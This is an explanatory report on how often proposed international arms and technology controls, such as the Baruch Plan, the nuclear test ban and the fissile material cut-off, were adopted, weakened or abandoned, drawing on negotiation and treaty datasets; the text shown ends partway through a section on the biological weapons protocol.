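# How often proposed international controls on technology have been adopted, weakened or abandoned, and what this implies for AI

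## What counts as a proposal, and what counts as success?

International controls on technology are agreements by which states limit what they, their companies or their scientists may build, test, sell or use. Governments, international bodies and groups of experts have proposed many of them since 1946, when the United States called for placing atomic energy under an international authority. The proposals have covered subjects including nuclear tests, nerve gas, refrigerants, gene editing and, most recently, artificial intelligence. Some became treaties that nearly every state has joined, while others never led to a first meeting.

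The success rate of proposed controls depends on what counts as a proposal and what counts as success. If we count only proposals that reached formal negotiations, and treat an agreed text as success, most succeed. Few do if we count every serious proposal and require a lasting limit that inspectors can check and that binds the leading powers.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, can count as a success or a failure depending on the measure. It is a success if agreeing on a text is enough. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996 with 158 states in favour and three against, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026), and thirty years on, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it. It is a failure if a treaty must be in force to count, because nine states whose ratification it requires, including the United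 States, China and Russia, have withheld or revoked it. It looks like a success again if the measure is actual explosions. The world has largely observed an informal ban on testing, and only North Korea has exploded a nuclear device this century, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

### The stages of a control

A fully successful control passes through nine stages, any of which can go wrong: proposal, opening of talks, agreed text, signature, ratification, entry into force, membership of the states that matter, compliance, and survival.

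A proposal here means a specific international limit that a government, an international body or an organised group of experts has publicly put forward. A speech in favour of responsible use does not count, because it contains no such limit. The most common problem at this stage is timing. Bennett (2025), in *Evolution of Treaties*, drew on interviews with 21 negotiators, diplomats and other experts and concluded that even a great idea has no chance if its sponsors introduce it at the wrong geopolitical moment. Governments that wanted a chemical weapons ban worked on ways to verify it for about 30 years before the end of the Cold War made a treaty possible. Because a proposal can go unadopted for decades and still succeed, it is hard to say that any proposal has failed for good.

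Talks on a proposed treaty may never open. The standing forum for disarmament treaties, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, works by consensus, so any one participating state can block a decision. Consensus is weaker than unanimity. Disarmament Awareness Day's *The meaning of consensus in the context of multilateral disarmament* (2026) explains that it requires only that no state formally object, and a state may accept a text while keeping serious reservations about it. It also notes that one objection is enough to prolong a stalemate over whether to negotiate at all, and that other states that share the objection can avoid voicing it themselves. The Conference's last substantive negotiation was on the test ban. In a decision of March 2022, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, its members acknowledged a "longstanding impasse" over starting another. The best-known proposal to stall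 there is the Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty, which would ban producing nuclear material for weapons. Its supporters meant it as the next step after the test ban, but formal negotiations never began.

Talks that do open can still produce no text, or only a weak one. The United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on anti-satellite weapons when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and Bennett's interviewees said the invasion directly caused the ban to be abandoned. Bennett found that large negotiations essentially always end at the lowest common denominator, and that negotiators agree on a text far more easily when it has no specific verification regime. A consensus rule also lets states block a text at the last moment. Several states, India in particular, blocked the finished test-ban text in Geneva in August 1996, and Australia rescued it by taking it to the General Assembly,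 where a majority could adopt it. States reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty found no such alternative in May 2026, and their conference ended without agreement on a fourth draft of its outcome document (Global Issues, *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus*, 2026).

The number of signatures is a poor measure of how many states a treaty binds. Under the rules in the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a state that signs subject to ratification takes on no positive obligations. It must only refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

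After signing a treaty, a state becomes bound by ratifying it, which means securing domestic approval and then depositing a formal instrument with the treaty's custodian. Ratification generally has no deadline, so one parliament can hold up a treaty indefinitely. President Clinton signed the nuclear test ban treaty in September 1996, but when the US Senate voted on it three years later, it fell well short of the required two-thirds majority. No later president has brought it back for a vote.

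Entry into force is the date on which a treaty becomes law for its parties, usually after a number of ratifications set by the negotiators. A 1967 protocol on refugees needed six states, and the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court needed 60. The test ban needs 44 named states, chosen because they had nuclear programmes, so any one of them can delay the treaty's entry into force. OECD-NEA's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* lists the nine still missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Treaties on subjects other than weapons can also take years. States signed the "treaty on treaties", which codifies the rules for making all the others, in May 1969, and it entered into force in January 1980, according to LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. Its sister agreement of 1986, the United Nations'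 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations*, still doesn't have the 35 ratifications it needs.

A low threshold also has a drawback, because a treaty can enter into force without the states whose conduct it is meant to change. States adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017, and it was in force by January 2021 (Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, 2026), but no nuclear-armed state has joined. The drafters of the test ban instead made entry into force depend on the states that mattered, and the treaty, which dates from 1996, is still not in force because some of them have not ratified it.

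Parties may then cheat, or accuse one another of cheating. In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting nuclear tests, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Such disputes are the reason for verification, which means any way of checking that parties keep an agreement, from satellites to on-site inspectors. The test ban relies mainly on a network of stations that record shock waves in the ground, sea and air and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases. Of the 321 planned stations, 293 are certified, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, the body preparing for the treaty's entry into force. The network detected all of North Korea's tests, but inspectors cannot visit a suspected site until the treaty is in force. Even where a treaty has no verification system of its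 own, Bennett points out, intelligence agencies can still find out a certain amount, at least in larger countries. States have less confidence in those findings, however.

The last stage is survival, and an agreement can fail at it after years of working as intended. New START, which capped the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026 with no successor. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), observed that this left no mandatory inspections and no agreed caps on deployments between the two countries. States can also leave a treaty before it expires. The test ban, like many arms treaties, lets a state withdraw if it gives six months' notice and states the "extraordinary events" that justify leaving. In November 2023, Russia instead revoked its ratification, while promising not to test unless the United States did so first.

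### Treaties, political commitments and supplier groups

Some controls skip several of these stages because they are not treaties. A treaty creates obligations that bind under international law, and the United Nations handbook contrasts these with "mere political commitments". A document's title does not determine whether it is a treaty, so even an exchange of letters can be one if the parties clearly intend it to bind them.

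A political commitment is an agreement between states that is not legally binding. Lawyers have long lacked a settled definition, and the UN's International Law Commission is now drafting one. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents the version its drafting committee had reached by June, which covers a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. The words "as such" allow for indirect legal effects, since the agreement may still bind a participant under its own domestic law or be used to interpret a treaty. States can conclude political commitments quickly because they don't have to wait for ratification or entry into force. However, a count of "agreements reached" that lumps these commitments together with treaties will overstate how much states have bound themselves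 to do.

Supplier groups, or export control regimes, are a third kind. Their members are supplier states that agree which goods and know-how to withhold from others. Examples are the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which came together after India's nuclear test of 1974; the Missile Technology Control Regime; and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). Bennett doesn't count such groups as arms control, partly because they are not legally binding but mainly because they are one-sided, with suppliers restricting what others can buy without any exchange of restraints. The distinction is fair and is a reason to count these groups separately, but it is hardly a reason to leave them out of a history of international controls.

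A moratorium is a temporary halt to an activity, voluntary or binding. The long pause in nuclear testing is mostly voluntary. The United States last tested in 1992 and China in 1996, and no treaty in force bars either country from testing underground. The pause has outlasted the New START treaty, which lasted 15 years, but a single government can end a voluntary halt at any time. On 30 October 2025, Trump announced on social media that he had ordered testing to resume. The energy secretary denied that any tests were planned, and eleven months later the Council on Foreign Relations found that none had taken place.

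### Turning a history into a rate

In statistics, a base rate is the share of past cases of some kind that had a given outcome, and it is used as a starting estimate for a new case. The reference class is the set of past cases to which the new one is compared. Choosing the reference class is often harder than calculating the base rate, as an invented example shows.

Suppose governments and experts make 100 proposals. Talks open on 40 of them. Negotiators agree on a text for 32 of the 40, and 20 of those texts enter into force with the main powers as members.

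| Counting from | Share reaching talks | Share reaching an agreed text | Share in force with the main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 proposals | 40% | 32% | 20% |
| 40 sets of talks | – | 80% | 50% |
| 32 agreed texts | – | – | 62.5% |

The success rate is 80 percent if we ask how often talks produce a text, and 20 percent if we ask how often a proposal ends up in force with the powers that matter. The stages multiply (0.40 × 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.20), so the overall rate can be low even though more than half of the cases get through each of the later stages. Which row to use depends on the new case. A proposal on which talks have already opened belongs with the 40 that reached talks, and the 20 percent figure would understate its chances. A proposal that exists only as an open letter belongs with the full 100. Turning these shares into a forecast takes further steps, which are described near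 the end.

In the example, 60 of the 80 failures happen before any talks open, which is the stage with the worst records. If historians can find only 15 of those 60 proposals, the record holds 55 proposals and the same 20 successes, so the success rate appears to be 36 percent when it is really 20 percent. This is selection bias, which occurs here because failed proposals are less likely to be recorded than successful ones. Historians' interest in famous failures over dull agreements that worked probably offsets some of this bias, but is unlikely to have as strong an effect.

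Bennett's own study illustrates the problem. It identified 35 arms control treaties that states had enacted and examined ten closely, chosen using criteria that included wide ratification, good compliance and reduction of harm. This is a sensible way to learn how successful treaties come about, but it cannot show how often attempts succeed, and a feature common to all ten might be just as common among failed attempts. Bennett knew that written sources would have little on the failures and used the interviews partly to fill that gap. The next two sections discuss larger datasets of arms control negotiations and agreements, which go somewhat further towards filling it.

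### The three outcome codes

Every table of cases in the later sections compares the first formal version of a proposal with its outcome as of December 2026. A proposal is coded as *adopted* if states agreed to it with its main limit intact, *weakened* if they agreed only after cutting the main limit, making it voluntary or removing the checks, and *abandoned* if it was dropped or has stalled without agreement. The first formal version is the baseline because proposals shrink during negotiation, and nearly every treaty would look like a complete success if compared with its own final draft.

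A proposal's code also depends on when it is assigned. The test-ban talks of the late 1950s aimed to end all nuclear tests, but the resulting 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests. A coder in 1970 would have had to mark the proposal *weakened*. The 1996 treaty bans all nuclear explosions, so the proposal is now coded *adopted*, even though that treaty is not in force. New START also counts as *adopted*, despite having expired, because the codes cover only what states agreed to. Whether an agreement took effect, whom it bound and how long it lasted are recorded separately. The fissile material treaty is coded *abandoned*, but one successful round of talks could change that.

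Of the three codes, *weakened* requires the most judgement, because people can disagree about what the main limit was. Some critics objected in 1996 that weapons development could continue under the test ban, because it still permitted computer simulations and subcritical tests (experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction). A reader who thinks the real aim was to stop new weapons, rather than to stop explosions, could reasonably code the same treaty *weakened*.

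The tables list well-documented cases rather than random samples, so a percentage from any one table describes only the cases in it. The rate for all proposals ever made is probably lower, because the proposals missing from the record are mostly ones nobody took up.

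## How often have arms control proposals led to agreements?

About four in five formal arms control negotiations involving the United States between 1945 and 2010 ended in an agreement. That figure comes from Amy Nelson's 2013 doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, which is unusual in recording failed talks alongside successful ones. The share of proposals that led to agreements is much lower, because many never reached formal talks.

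### Negotiations between 1945 and 2010

Nelson's dataset has 43 cases, running from the American plan for atomic energy in 1946 to New START in 2010. The parties reached an agreement in 35 of them, or 81 percent, although the dissertation's text gives the figure as 78 percent. The SALT I talks count twice because they produced both a cap on offensive missiles and a treaty limiting missile defences. Counting them once gives 34 of 42, which is still 81 percent.

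| Negotiations | Ended in agreement | Share | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35 of 43 | 81% | 67–90% |
| Bilateral | 16 of 21 | 76% | 55–89% |
| Multilateral | 19 of 22 | 86% | 67–95% |
| Nuclear weapons, all kinds | 16 of 20 | 80% | 58–92% |
| Limits on nuclear arsenals | 8 of 11 | 73% | 43–90% |
| Nuclear testing | 4 of 7 | 57% | 25–84% |
| Conventional weapons | 5 of 7 | 71% | 36–92% |
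| Chemical and biological weapons | 5 of 5 | 100% | 57–100% |
| Sea and space | 3 of 8 | 38% | 14–69% |

The counts are Nelson's, and some negotiations appear under more than one subject. The intervals use the Wilson formula, a standard method for small samples, and give the range of underlying success rates that fit each count reasonably well. They assume that the cases are independent draws from a larger pool of similar talks. The talks are not really independent, since one treaty often leads to the next, so the true uncertainty is larger.

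Most of the differences between rows are too small to mean much. Nelson suggests that multilateral talks may succeed more often because more participants create more political will to finish. An earlier study by Daniel Druckman of 23 negotiations on several subjects found that bilateral talks did better. The gap in Nelson's data also depends heavily on how one case is classified. The dataset treats the 1946 atomic energy plan as bilateral, but a United Nations commission of twelve states negotiated it. Counting it as multilateral changes the rates to 80 percent for bilateral talks (16 of 20) and 83 percent for multilateral ones (19 of 23).

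The low rate for nuclear testing has a more plausible explanation. Nelson argues that a test ban stops a state from developing new weapons, whereas a cap on numbers may not affect its ability to deter an attack. States might therefore find it easier to give up some existing weapons than the chance of better ones, but seven cases are too few to establish this.

The figure for sea and space is probably a mistake. It implies that five negotiations on those subjects failed, but only three of the eight failures had much to do with either: the anti-satellite talks and two summits at which space-based missile defence was a major issue. At least four of the successes concerned the sea or space. If Nelson swapped the numbers of successes and failures, the rate would be 5 of 8, or 63 percent, with an interval of 31 to 86 percent.

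Thirteen of the 35 agreements limited no weapons. Ten of them dealt with communication, military conduct or transparency, such as the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, and three created supplier groups. Formal talks on weapons limits succeeded about as often as the rest. Excluding the 13 agreements, along with two failed negotiations of the same kinds, leaves 22 agreements from 28 attempts, or 79 percent. Including these agreements, which might be easier to reach, therefore does not inflate the overall rate much.

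About three quarters of the talks ended within four years, whether they succeeded or failed, though the longest lasted 17. Of those that continued, only about half succeeded during the following six years. Nelson concludes that negotiators should aim to finish within four years and scale back their efforts after that. This advice goes further than the evidence. Only about eleven negotiations lasted longer than four years, and difficult subjects may take longer and fail more often, in which case a deadline would not help. Negotiators in Geneva worked on the Chemical Weapons Convention from 1980 to 1992, and giving up after four years would have been a mistake.

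### The eight failures

Five of the eight failures in Nelson's dataset were classed as bilateral:

- the American atomic energy plan of 1946, known as the Baruch Plan
- the US–Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons, which ended in 1979
- the US–Soviet talks on conventional arms sales, also ending in 1979
- the Geneva summit of 1985
- the Reykjavik summit of 1986.

The other three were multilateral:

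- a conference on preventing surprise attacks, held in Geneva in 1958
- the talks between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain on a complete nuclear test ban, which Nelson dates to 1981
- the talks on reducing conventional forces in central Europe, which ran from 1973 to 1989.

Some of these proposals look less like failures given what followed. At Reykjavik, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed eliminating whole categories of nuclear weapons, but they could not agree on limits to Reagan's missile defence programme. Fourteen months later they signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The European force talks were stuck for 16 years, partly because of a dispute over how many troops the Soviet bloc had. Negotiators resolved this in successor talks, which produced a treaty in 1990. The complete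 test ban had an agreed text by 1996.

The Geneva summit is also a doubtful case because it was mainly a first meeting between the two leaders, who issued a joint statement and agreed to meet again. If we treat both summits as steps in a longer negotiation rather than as separate attempts, the overall success rate rises to 35 of 41, or 85 percent.

### What the dataset leaves out

Nelson excluded talks in which the United States did not take part, as well as talks with too little documentation or none in English. This removed the treaties that made Latin America and the South Pacific nuclear-free zones. Nelson also left out protocols and renegotiations of existing treaties, and campaigns that were mainly humanitarian, such as those against landmines and cluster munitions. Nelson excluded negotiations with more than 55 states because the coding software couldn't handle them.

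These rules bias the rate in both directions. The dissertation names eight agreements that the rules exclude, and adding them would raise the rate. But the rule against protocols also excludes the failed attempt to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, and the documentation rule probably excludes more failures than successes, which again introduces selection bias.

At least one failure that seems to meet the criteria is missing. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed a treaty banning radiological weapons, which would spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. A disarmament forum of about 40 states negotiated on it through the 1980s. The states disagreed over whether the treaty should also ban attacks on nuclear power plants, and the talks lapsed without an agreement.

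Adding the eight excluded agreements and these two failures gives 43 of 53, or 81 percent. The rate for formal talks therefore doesn't seem to depend much on the selection rules, at least for well-known cases.

The period covered is a bigger limitation. Only two of the 43 cases date from after 1996, and both are nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia. The dataset mostly covers the Cold War and the few years after it, when the two largest military powers were used to negotiating with each other. Later governments often took other approaches. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) notes that the George W. Bush administration usually preferred unilateral or ad hoc measures to formal treaties. Nelson's data exclude unilateral measures, so we can't tell from them whether unilateral restraint replaced some negotiations after 1996.

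### Counting from proposals

Calculating how often arms control proposals lead to agreements would require a list of all proposals, including those that were never negotiated. Kreps's dataset, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, may be the closest thing to such a list. It covers agreements proposed since 1945 and gives dates of signature and entry into force for those that got that far, but its public description doesn't include totals or success rates. The 2018 article of the same title is instead about how states decide how legally binding to make their agreements.

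The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, has a database of 128 arms control agreements, more than three times as many as Nelson's. It is useful for studying what happens after signature, and shows, for example, that 33 states have signed the Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying it. But it leaves out proposals that failed, so it can't be used to work out how often proposals lead to agreements.

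The table below applies the three outcome codes to 15 prominent proposals. Several had informal forerunners, so a different starting date could change a proposal's code.

| Proposal | First formal version | Outcome by December 2026 | In Nelson's data? | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | 1946: international ownership of dangerous atomic activities, then no atomic bombs | Deadlocked by 1948 | Yes | Abandoned |
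| Complete test ban | 1958: no nuclear tests | Text agreed in 1996, not in force | Yes | Adopted |
| Partial test ban | 1962: no tests in the air, in space or under water | Treaty of 1963 | Yes | Adopted |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | 1965: no further nuclear-armed states | Treaty of 1968 | Yes | Adopted |
| Seabed treaty | 1969: no military use of the seabed | Treaty of 1971 bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction there | Yes | Weakened |
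| Moon Agreement | 1971: no military use of the Moon | Agreed in 1979, but the United States, Russia and China never joined | Yes | Adopted |
| Chemical weapons ban | 1972: no development, production or stockpiling | Convention agreed in 1992 | Yes | Adopted |
| Ban on environmental warfare | 1974: no military modification of the environment | Convention of 1977 covers only widespread, long-lasting or severe effects | Yes | Weakened |
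| Anti-satellite limits | 1978: US–Soviet limits on weapons against satellites | Talks ended in 1979 | Yes | Abandoned |
| Radiological weapons ban | 1979: no radiological weapons | Talks lapsed in the early 1990s | No | Abandoned |
| Nuclear freeze | 1980: US–Soviet halt to testing, production and deployment | Never negotiated | No | Abandoned |
| Space weapons ban | 1981: no weapons stationed in space | Never formally negotiated | No | Abandoned |
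| Elimination of intermediate-range missiles | 1981: no such US or Soviet missiles on land | Treaty of 1987, ended in 2019 | Yes | Adopted |
| Fissile material cut-off | 1993: no production of nuclear material for weapons | Never formally negotiated | No | Abandoned |
| Nuclear ban treaty | 2016: no nuclear weapons | Treaty of 2017, without any nuclear-armed state | No | Adopted |

Seven of the 15 proposals (47 percent) were adopted with their main limit intact, two were adopted in weakened form, and six were abandoned. The nine that led to an agreement make up 60 percent of all the proposals and 75 percent of the 12 that reached formal negotiations.

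Ten of the fifteen proposals appear in Nelson's dataset, and eight of those ten led to agreements, which is almost exactly Nelson's overall rate. Of the five that do not appear, only the nuclear ban treaty was agreed, and it came after the dataset ends. Fifteen famous cases cannot give a precise rate, but they illustrate how a dataset that is accurate about negotiations can still overstate how often proposals lead to agreements.

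In both weakened treaties, governments narrowed the proposed ban to get a deal. The Soviet Union's 1969 draft would have banned all military use of the seabed beyond coastal waters. The United States wanted to keep military uses such as underwater devices for tracking submarines, and the final treaty banned only weapons of mass destruction. The original environmental warfare proposal was a broad ban on altering the environment or climate for military purposes, but the final convention applies only to hostile uses with effects above a high threshold.

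The nuclear freeze is the clearest example of a proposal that had wide support but was never formally negotiated. Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed in 1980 that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. A 1982 demonstration in New York supporting the freeze was one of the largest in American history, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the following year. The Reagan administration opposed it, arguing that a freeze would lock in Soviet advantages and remove the incentive to accept reductions.

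The table certainly omits many such proposals. If *u* proposals never reached the kind of formal talks that Nelson recorded, and none of them led to an agreement by another route, the success rate for all proposals would be 35 / (43 + *u*). That would be 41 percent if *u* were 43, and 20 percent if *u* were 132. Nobody has a reliable value for *u*, partly because it depends on how serious an idea must be to count. Even a modest number of missing proposals would change this rate more than any of the corrections to Nelson's data discussed above.

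### The Baruch Plan

The Baruch Plan was the first major proposal for controlling nuclear weapons and is still among the most ambitious. In November 1945, three months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for a UN commission on atomic energy. The Soviet Union agreed in December, and in January 1946 the General Assembly created the commission to propose ways to eliminate atomic weapons, with safeguards against violations.

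To decide what the American government should propose, a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked a group of advisers for a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its most influential member. The group concluded that inspection alone would not work. Civilian and military programmes would use much the same materials and plants, so inspectors would constantly have to judge whether a government's intentions were peaceful.

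The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, published in March 1946, proposed giving an international authority ownership or control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The authority would run the uranium mines and the plants that made material usable in bombs, while countries could carry out safer work under licence. This would make violations much easier to recognise, because a government that ran its own uranium mine would be breaking the rules whatever it intended to do with the uranium. The authority's plants would be spread across many countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would be warned and could respond using the plants on theirs.

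President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept the international authority but demanded guaranteed punishment for violators, which the five permanent members of the Security Council could not use their veto to escape. The plan would take effect in stages, and the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once an adequate control system was working.

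Baruch presented this version on 14 June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect, and would work out controls separately. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. The American plan would have required it to open its territory and halt its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs, whereas the United States would have had to destroy its bombs under the Soviet plan before it could be confident that nobody else was building any.

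The talks did not resolve this disagreement. The United States carried out two nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks. On 30 December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had little practical value because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. In 1947 the Soviet government offered to accept periodic inspections but still rejected international ownership. The commission reported in 1948 that it had reached an impasse. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the General Assembly dissolved the commission in 1952.

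Historians disagree about whether a better proposal could have succeeded. Some blame Baruch's insistence on removing the veto, which Acheson also considered a mistake. Removing the veto gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse and would have added little in practice, since no vote could have made it safe to punish a great power. Others think Stalin had already decided to build a bomb and would have rejected any plan that left the United States as the only country with working knowledge of how to make one. The second view seems stronger to the extent that the Soviet Union also objected to international ownership, which was central to the plan before Baruch changed it, though no one tested the original version.

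BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* uses the atomic proposals to identify two conditions that make governments more likely to take radical ideas seriously, a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in international politics. Both were present in 1946 and help explain how a plan for international ownership of an entire industry became official American policy, but they were not enough to produce an agreement. Some of the plan's aims survived in narrower form, notably in the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which inspects nuclear facilities but does not own them.

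### Two proposals stuck in the same forum

Proposals for a fissile material cut-off and a ban on space weapons both stalled under the consensus rule of the Conference on Disarmament. They remained on an official agenda for decades without reaching negotiations.

In 1993 the UN General Assembly called without a vote for a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons. The Conference on Disarmament agreed on a negotiating mandate in 1995, but left open whether the treaty would cover existing stocks as well as future production. A committee met in August 1998 but lapsed within weeks without negotiating any text. For several years afterwards, China would not agree to talks on fissile material unless the Conference also negotiated on weapons in space. The United States refused to negotiate on space, so neither subject moved forward.

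China dropped its condition in 2003, but by then the Bush administration had doubts about the treaty itself. In 2004 it announced that a cut-off could not be effectively verified and that it wanted a treaty without verification. The Obama administration reversed this, and in May 2009 the Conference adopted a programme of work that included negotiations. Pakistan then blocked the steps needed to carry it out. Its main objection was that a ban on future production alone would leave India with a permanent advantage in existing stocks. Over about a decade, each time one country dropped its objection, another raised its own.

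The Soviet Union submitted a draft treaty to ban space weapons in 1981. From 1985 to 1994, the Conference on Disarmament had a committee that could discuss the subject but had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. China and Russia proposed a new draft in 2008 and revised it in 2014. The United States objected that the draft had no verification system and did not restrict missiles fired at satellites from the ground, which China had tested in 2007. The draft's supporters replied that states could agree on the ban first and add verification later.

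By 1996, the United States, Russia, Britain and France had all announced that they had stopped producing fissile material for weapons. These announcements achieved part of what the cut-off treaty was meant to do, but they did not bind Pakistan or India, which continued to produce the material.

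## How many arms control agreements take effect, are verified and last?

Most arms control agreements that states conclude take effect, but far fewer have inspections. Every treaty to limit the American and Russian nuclear arsenals has either ended or never entered into force.

Uppsala University's database covers 128 agreements concluded between 1817 and 2021. Political scientists released it in June 2024 and extended it a year later, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. In April 2026 about 60 practitioners, researchers and students spent two days working with the data, and two of the resulting studies deal with ratification and verification. Both are short and omit most of their statistical detail, so their simple counts are more reliable than their explanations.

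### Entry into force

Nelson (2013), in *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, followed the 35 agreements in the dataset up to 2013. At least four of them never entered into force:

- SALT II, a US–Soviet cap on long-range nuclear weapons, signed in 1979
- a US–Soviet agreement of 1990 on destroying chemical weapons
- START II, which would have cut American and Russian warheads, signed in 1993
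- the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996.

That leaves 31 of 35 agreements, or 89 percent. Ten of the agreements were political commitments, which need no ratification. Without them, the figure is 21 of 25, or 84 percent.

Treaties on other subjects enter into force about as often. By June 1968, 138 of the 179 multilateral treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General had done so (77 percent), according to the Union of International Associations' *Limited acceptance of international treaties*. By July 1984, so had 43 of 53 inter-American treaties (81 percent). The UN now holds more than 560 multilateral treaties, but there seems to be no recent count of how many have entered into force.

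The rate is lower when the count includes proposals. Budlong (2021), in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, used Kreps's list of agreements proposed since 1945 and found that 29 of 48 had entered into force, or 60 percent. The 29 wrongly include the three-way test-ban talks of the late 1970s, which Budlong lists as a treaty in force since 1997 but which never produced a treaty. The corrected figure is 28 of 48, or 58 percent. Some of the rest, such as the Proliferation Security Initiative of 2003, are informal arrangements that no parliament had to approve.

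### Ratification gaps

A treaty's ratification gap is the share of its signatories that have not ratified it. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, in *Signed but Not Sealed*, found that large gaps are concentrated in a few agreements. The gap was 28 percent for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 27 percent for the Outer Space Treaty and 25 percent for the Arms Trade Treaty. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran has a gap of 100 percent, but only because its negotiators chose to make it a political commitment.

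Some of these figures are out of date. The database lists 33 signatories that have not ratified the Arms Trade Treaty, but the study's end note gives a newer figure of 25. For the nuclear ban treaty, the note gives 21 of 95 signatories. Both numbers are approximate because some states join a treaty without signing it first, but in each case about a fifth of signatories have not ratified.

The study also tested whether a treaty's gap was related to how many verification mechanisms it had, whether it had procedures for compliance and disputes, and whether it was bilateral or multilateral. None of these had a statistically significant relationship with the gap. If anything, treaties with more verification mechanisms had slightly smaller gaps.

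This is weak evidence that inspections do not deter signatories from ratifying, because counting mechanisms gives a mild check the same weight as an intrusive one. Negotiators also tend to drop provisions that they expect their parliaments to reject, so the provisions most likely to block ratification may never appear in a signed agreement. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that domestic politics explains the gaps, and point to the two-thirds majority that treaties need in the US Senate. They base this on earlier research and individual cases, since the database does not cover domestic politics.

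A treaty can also have a small gap and still not be in force, as with the test ban, whose gap is only 5 percent.

### The nuclear test ban

All five officially recognised nuclear powers had stopped testing by the time the test ban treaty opened for signature in September 1996. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China earlier in 1996. The treaty would have turned these separate decisions into a permanent legal ban.

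The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999. Only 48 senators voted for it, 19 short of the 67 needed, and 51 voted against. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small explosions, and that the United States might need to test its ageing weapons to check that they still worked. China had also signed but was in no hurry to ratify before the United States did. The treaty also requires ratification by India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have never signed it.

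If the treaty was not in force after three years, the states that had ratified it could call a conference on how to speed up ratification. They have held these conferences regularly since 1999, but a conference can only urge the remaining states to ratify and cannot waive the requirement that they do so.

Nuclear testing nearly stopped anyway. Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996, or about 40 a year. Since then, India and Pakistan (in 1998) and North Korea (between 2006 and 2017) have carried out about ten in total. The halt came before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused it, though the negotiations may have contributed.

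### How many agreements have verification?

Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted the 128 agreements in the Uppsala database by four levels of oversight:

1. **Verified compliance:** an independent body has rights of access and can confirm what states report.
2. **Demonstrated compliance:** states report on themselves, and nobody checks.
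3. **Consultation:** parties can raise concerns, but no binding procedure follows.
4. **None:** the agreement has no oversight at all.

The largest group of agreements, nearly 40 percent, has no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START.

The 40 percent figure covers two centuries, including a long period before satellites or international inspection agencies existed, so it may overstate how often modern agreements lack oversight. The study also uses "independent" loosely, since its examples of verified agreements include the SALT agreements, which each side checked with its own satellites, and the INF Treaty, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites.

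The zero for the 2000s also depends on coding. In 2006 five Central Asian states signed a treaty that created a nuclear-free zone and requires them to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Another researcher might have counted it. But one or two such cases would not change the pattern, because the fall from 17 is so large.

Wan and colleagues think that states accept verification only when they have some trust in each other and also feel very vulnerable, as they did around the end of the Cold War. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but the study does not test it against others. For example, states may already have concluded the agreements that were easiest to verify by 2000.

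### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors, and an attempt to add inspections failed in 2001. A state that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. After joining, the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992.

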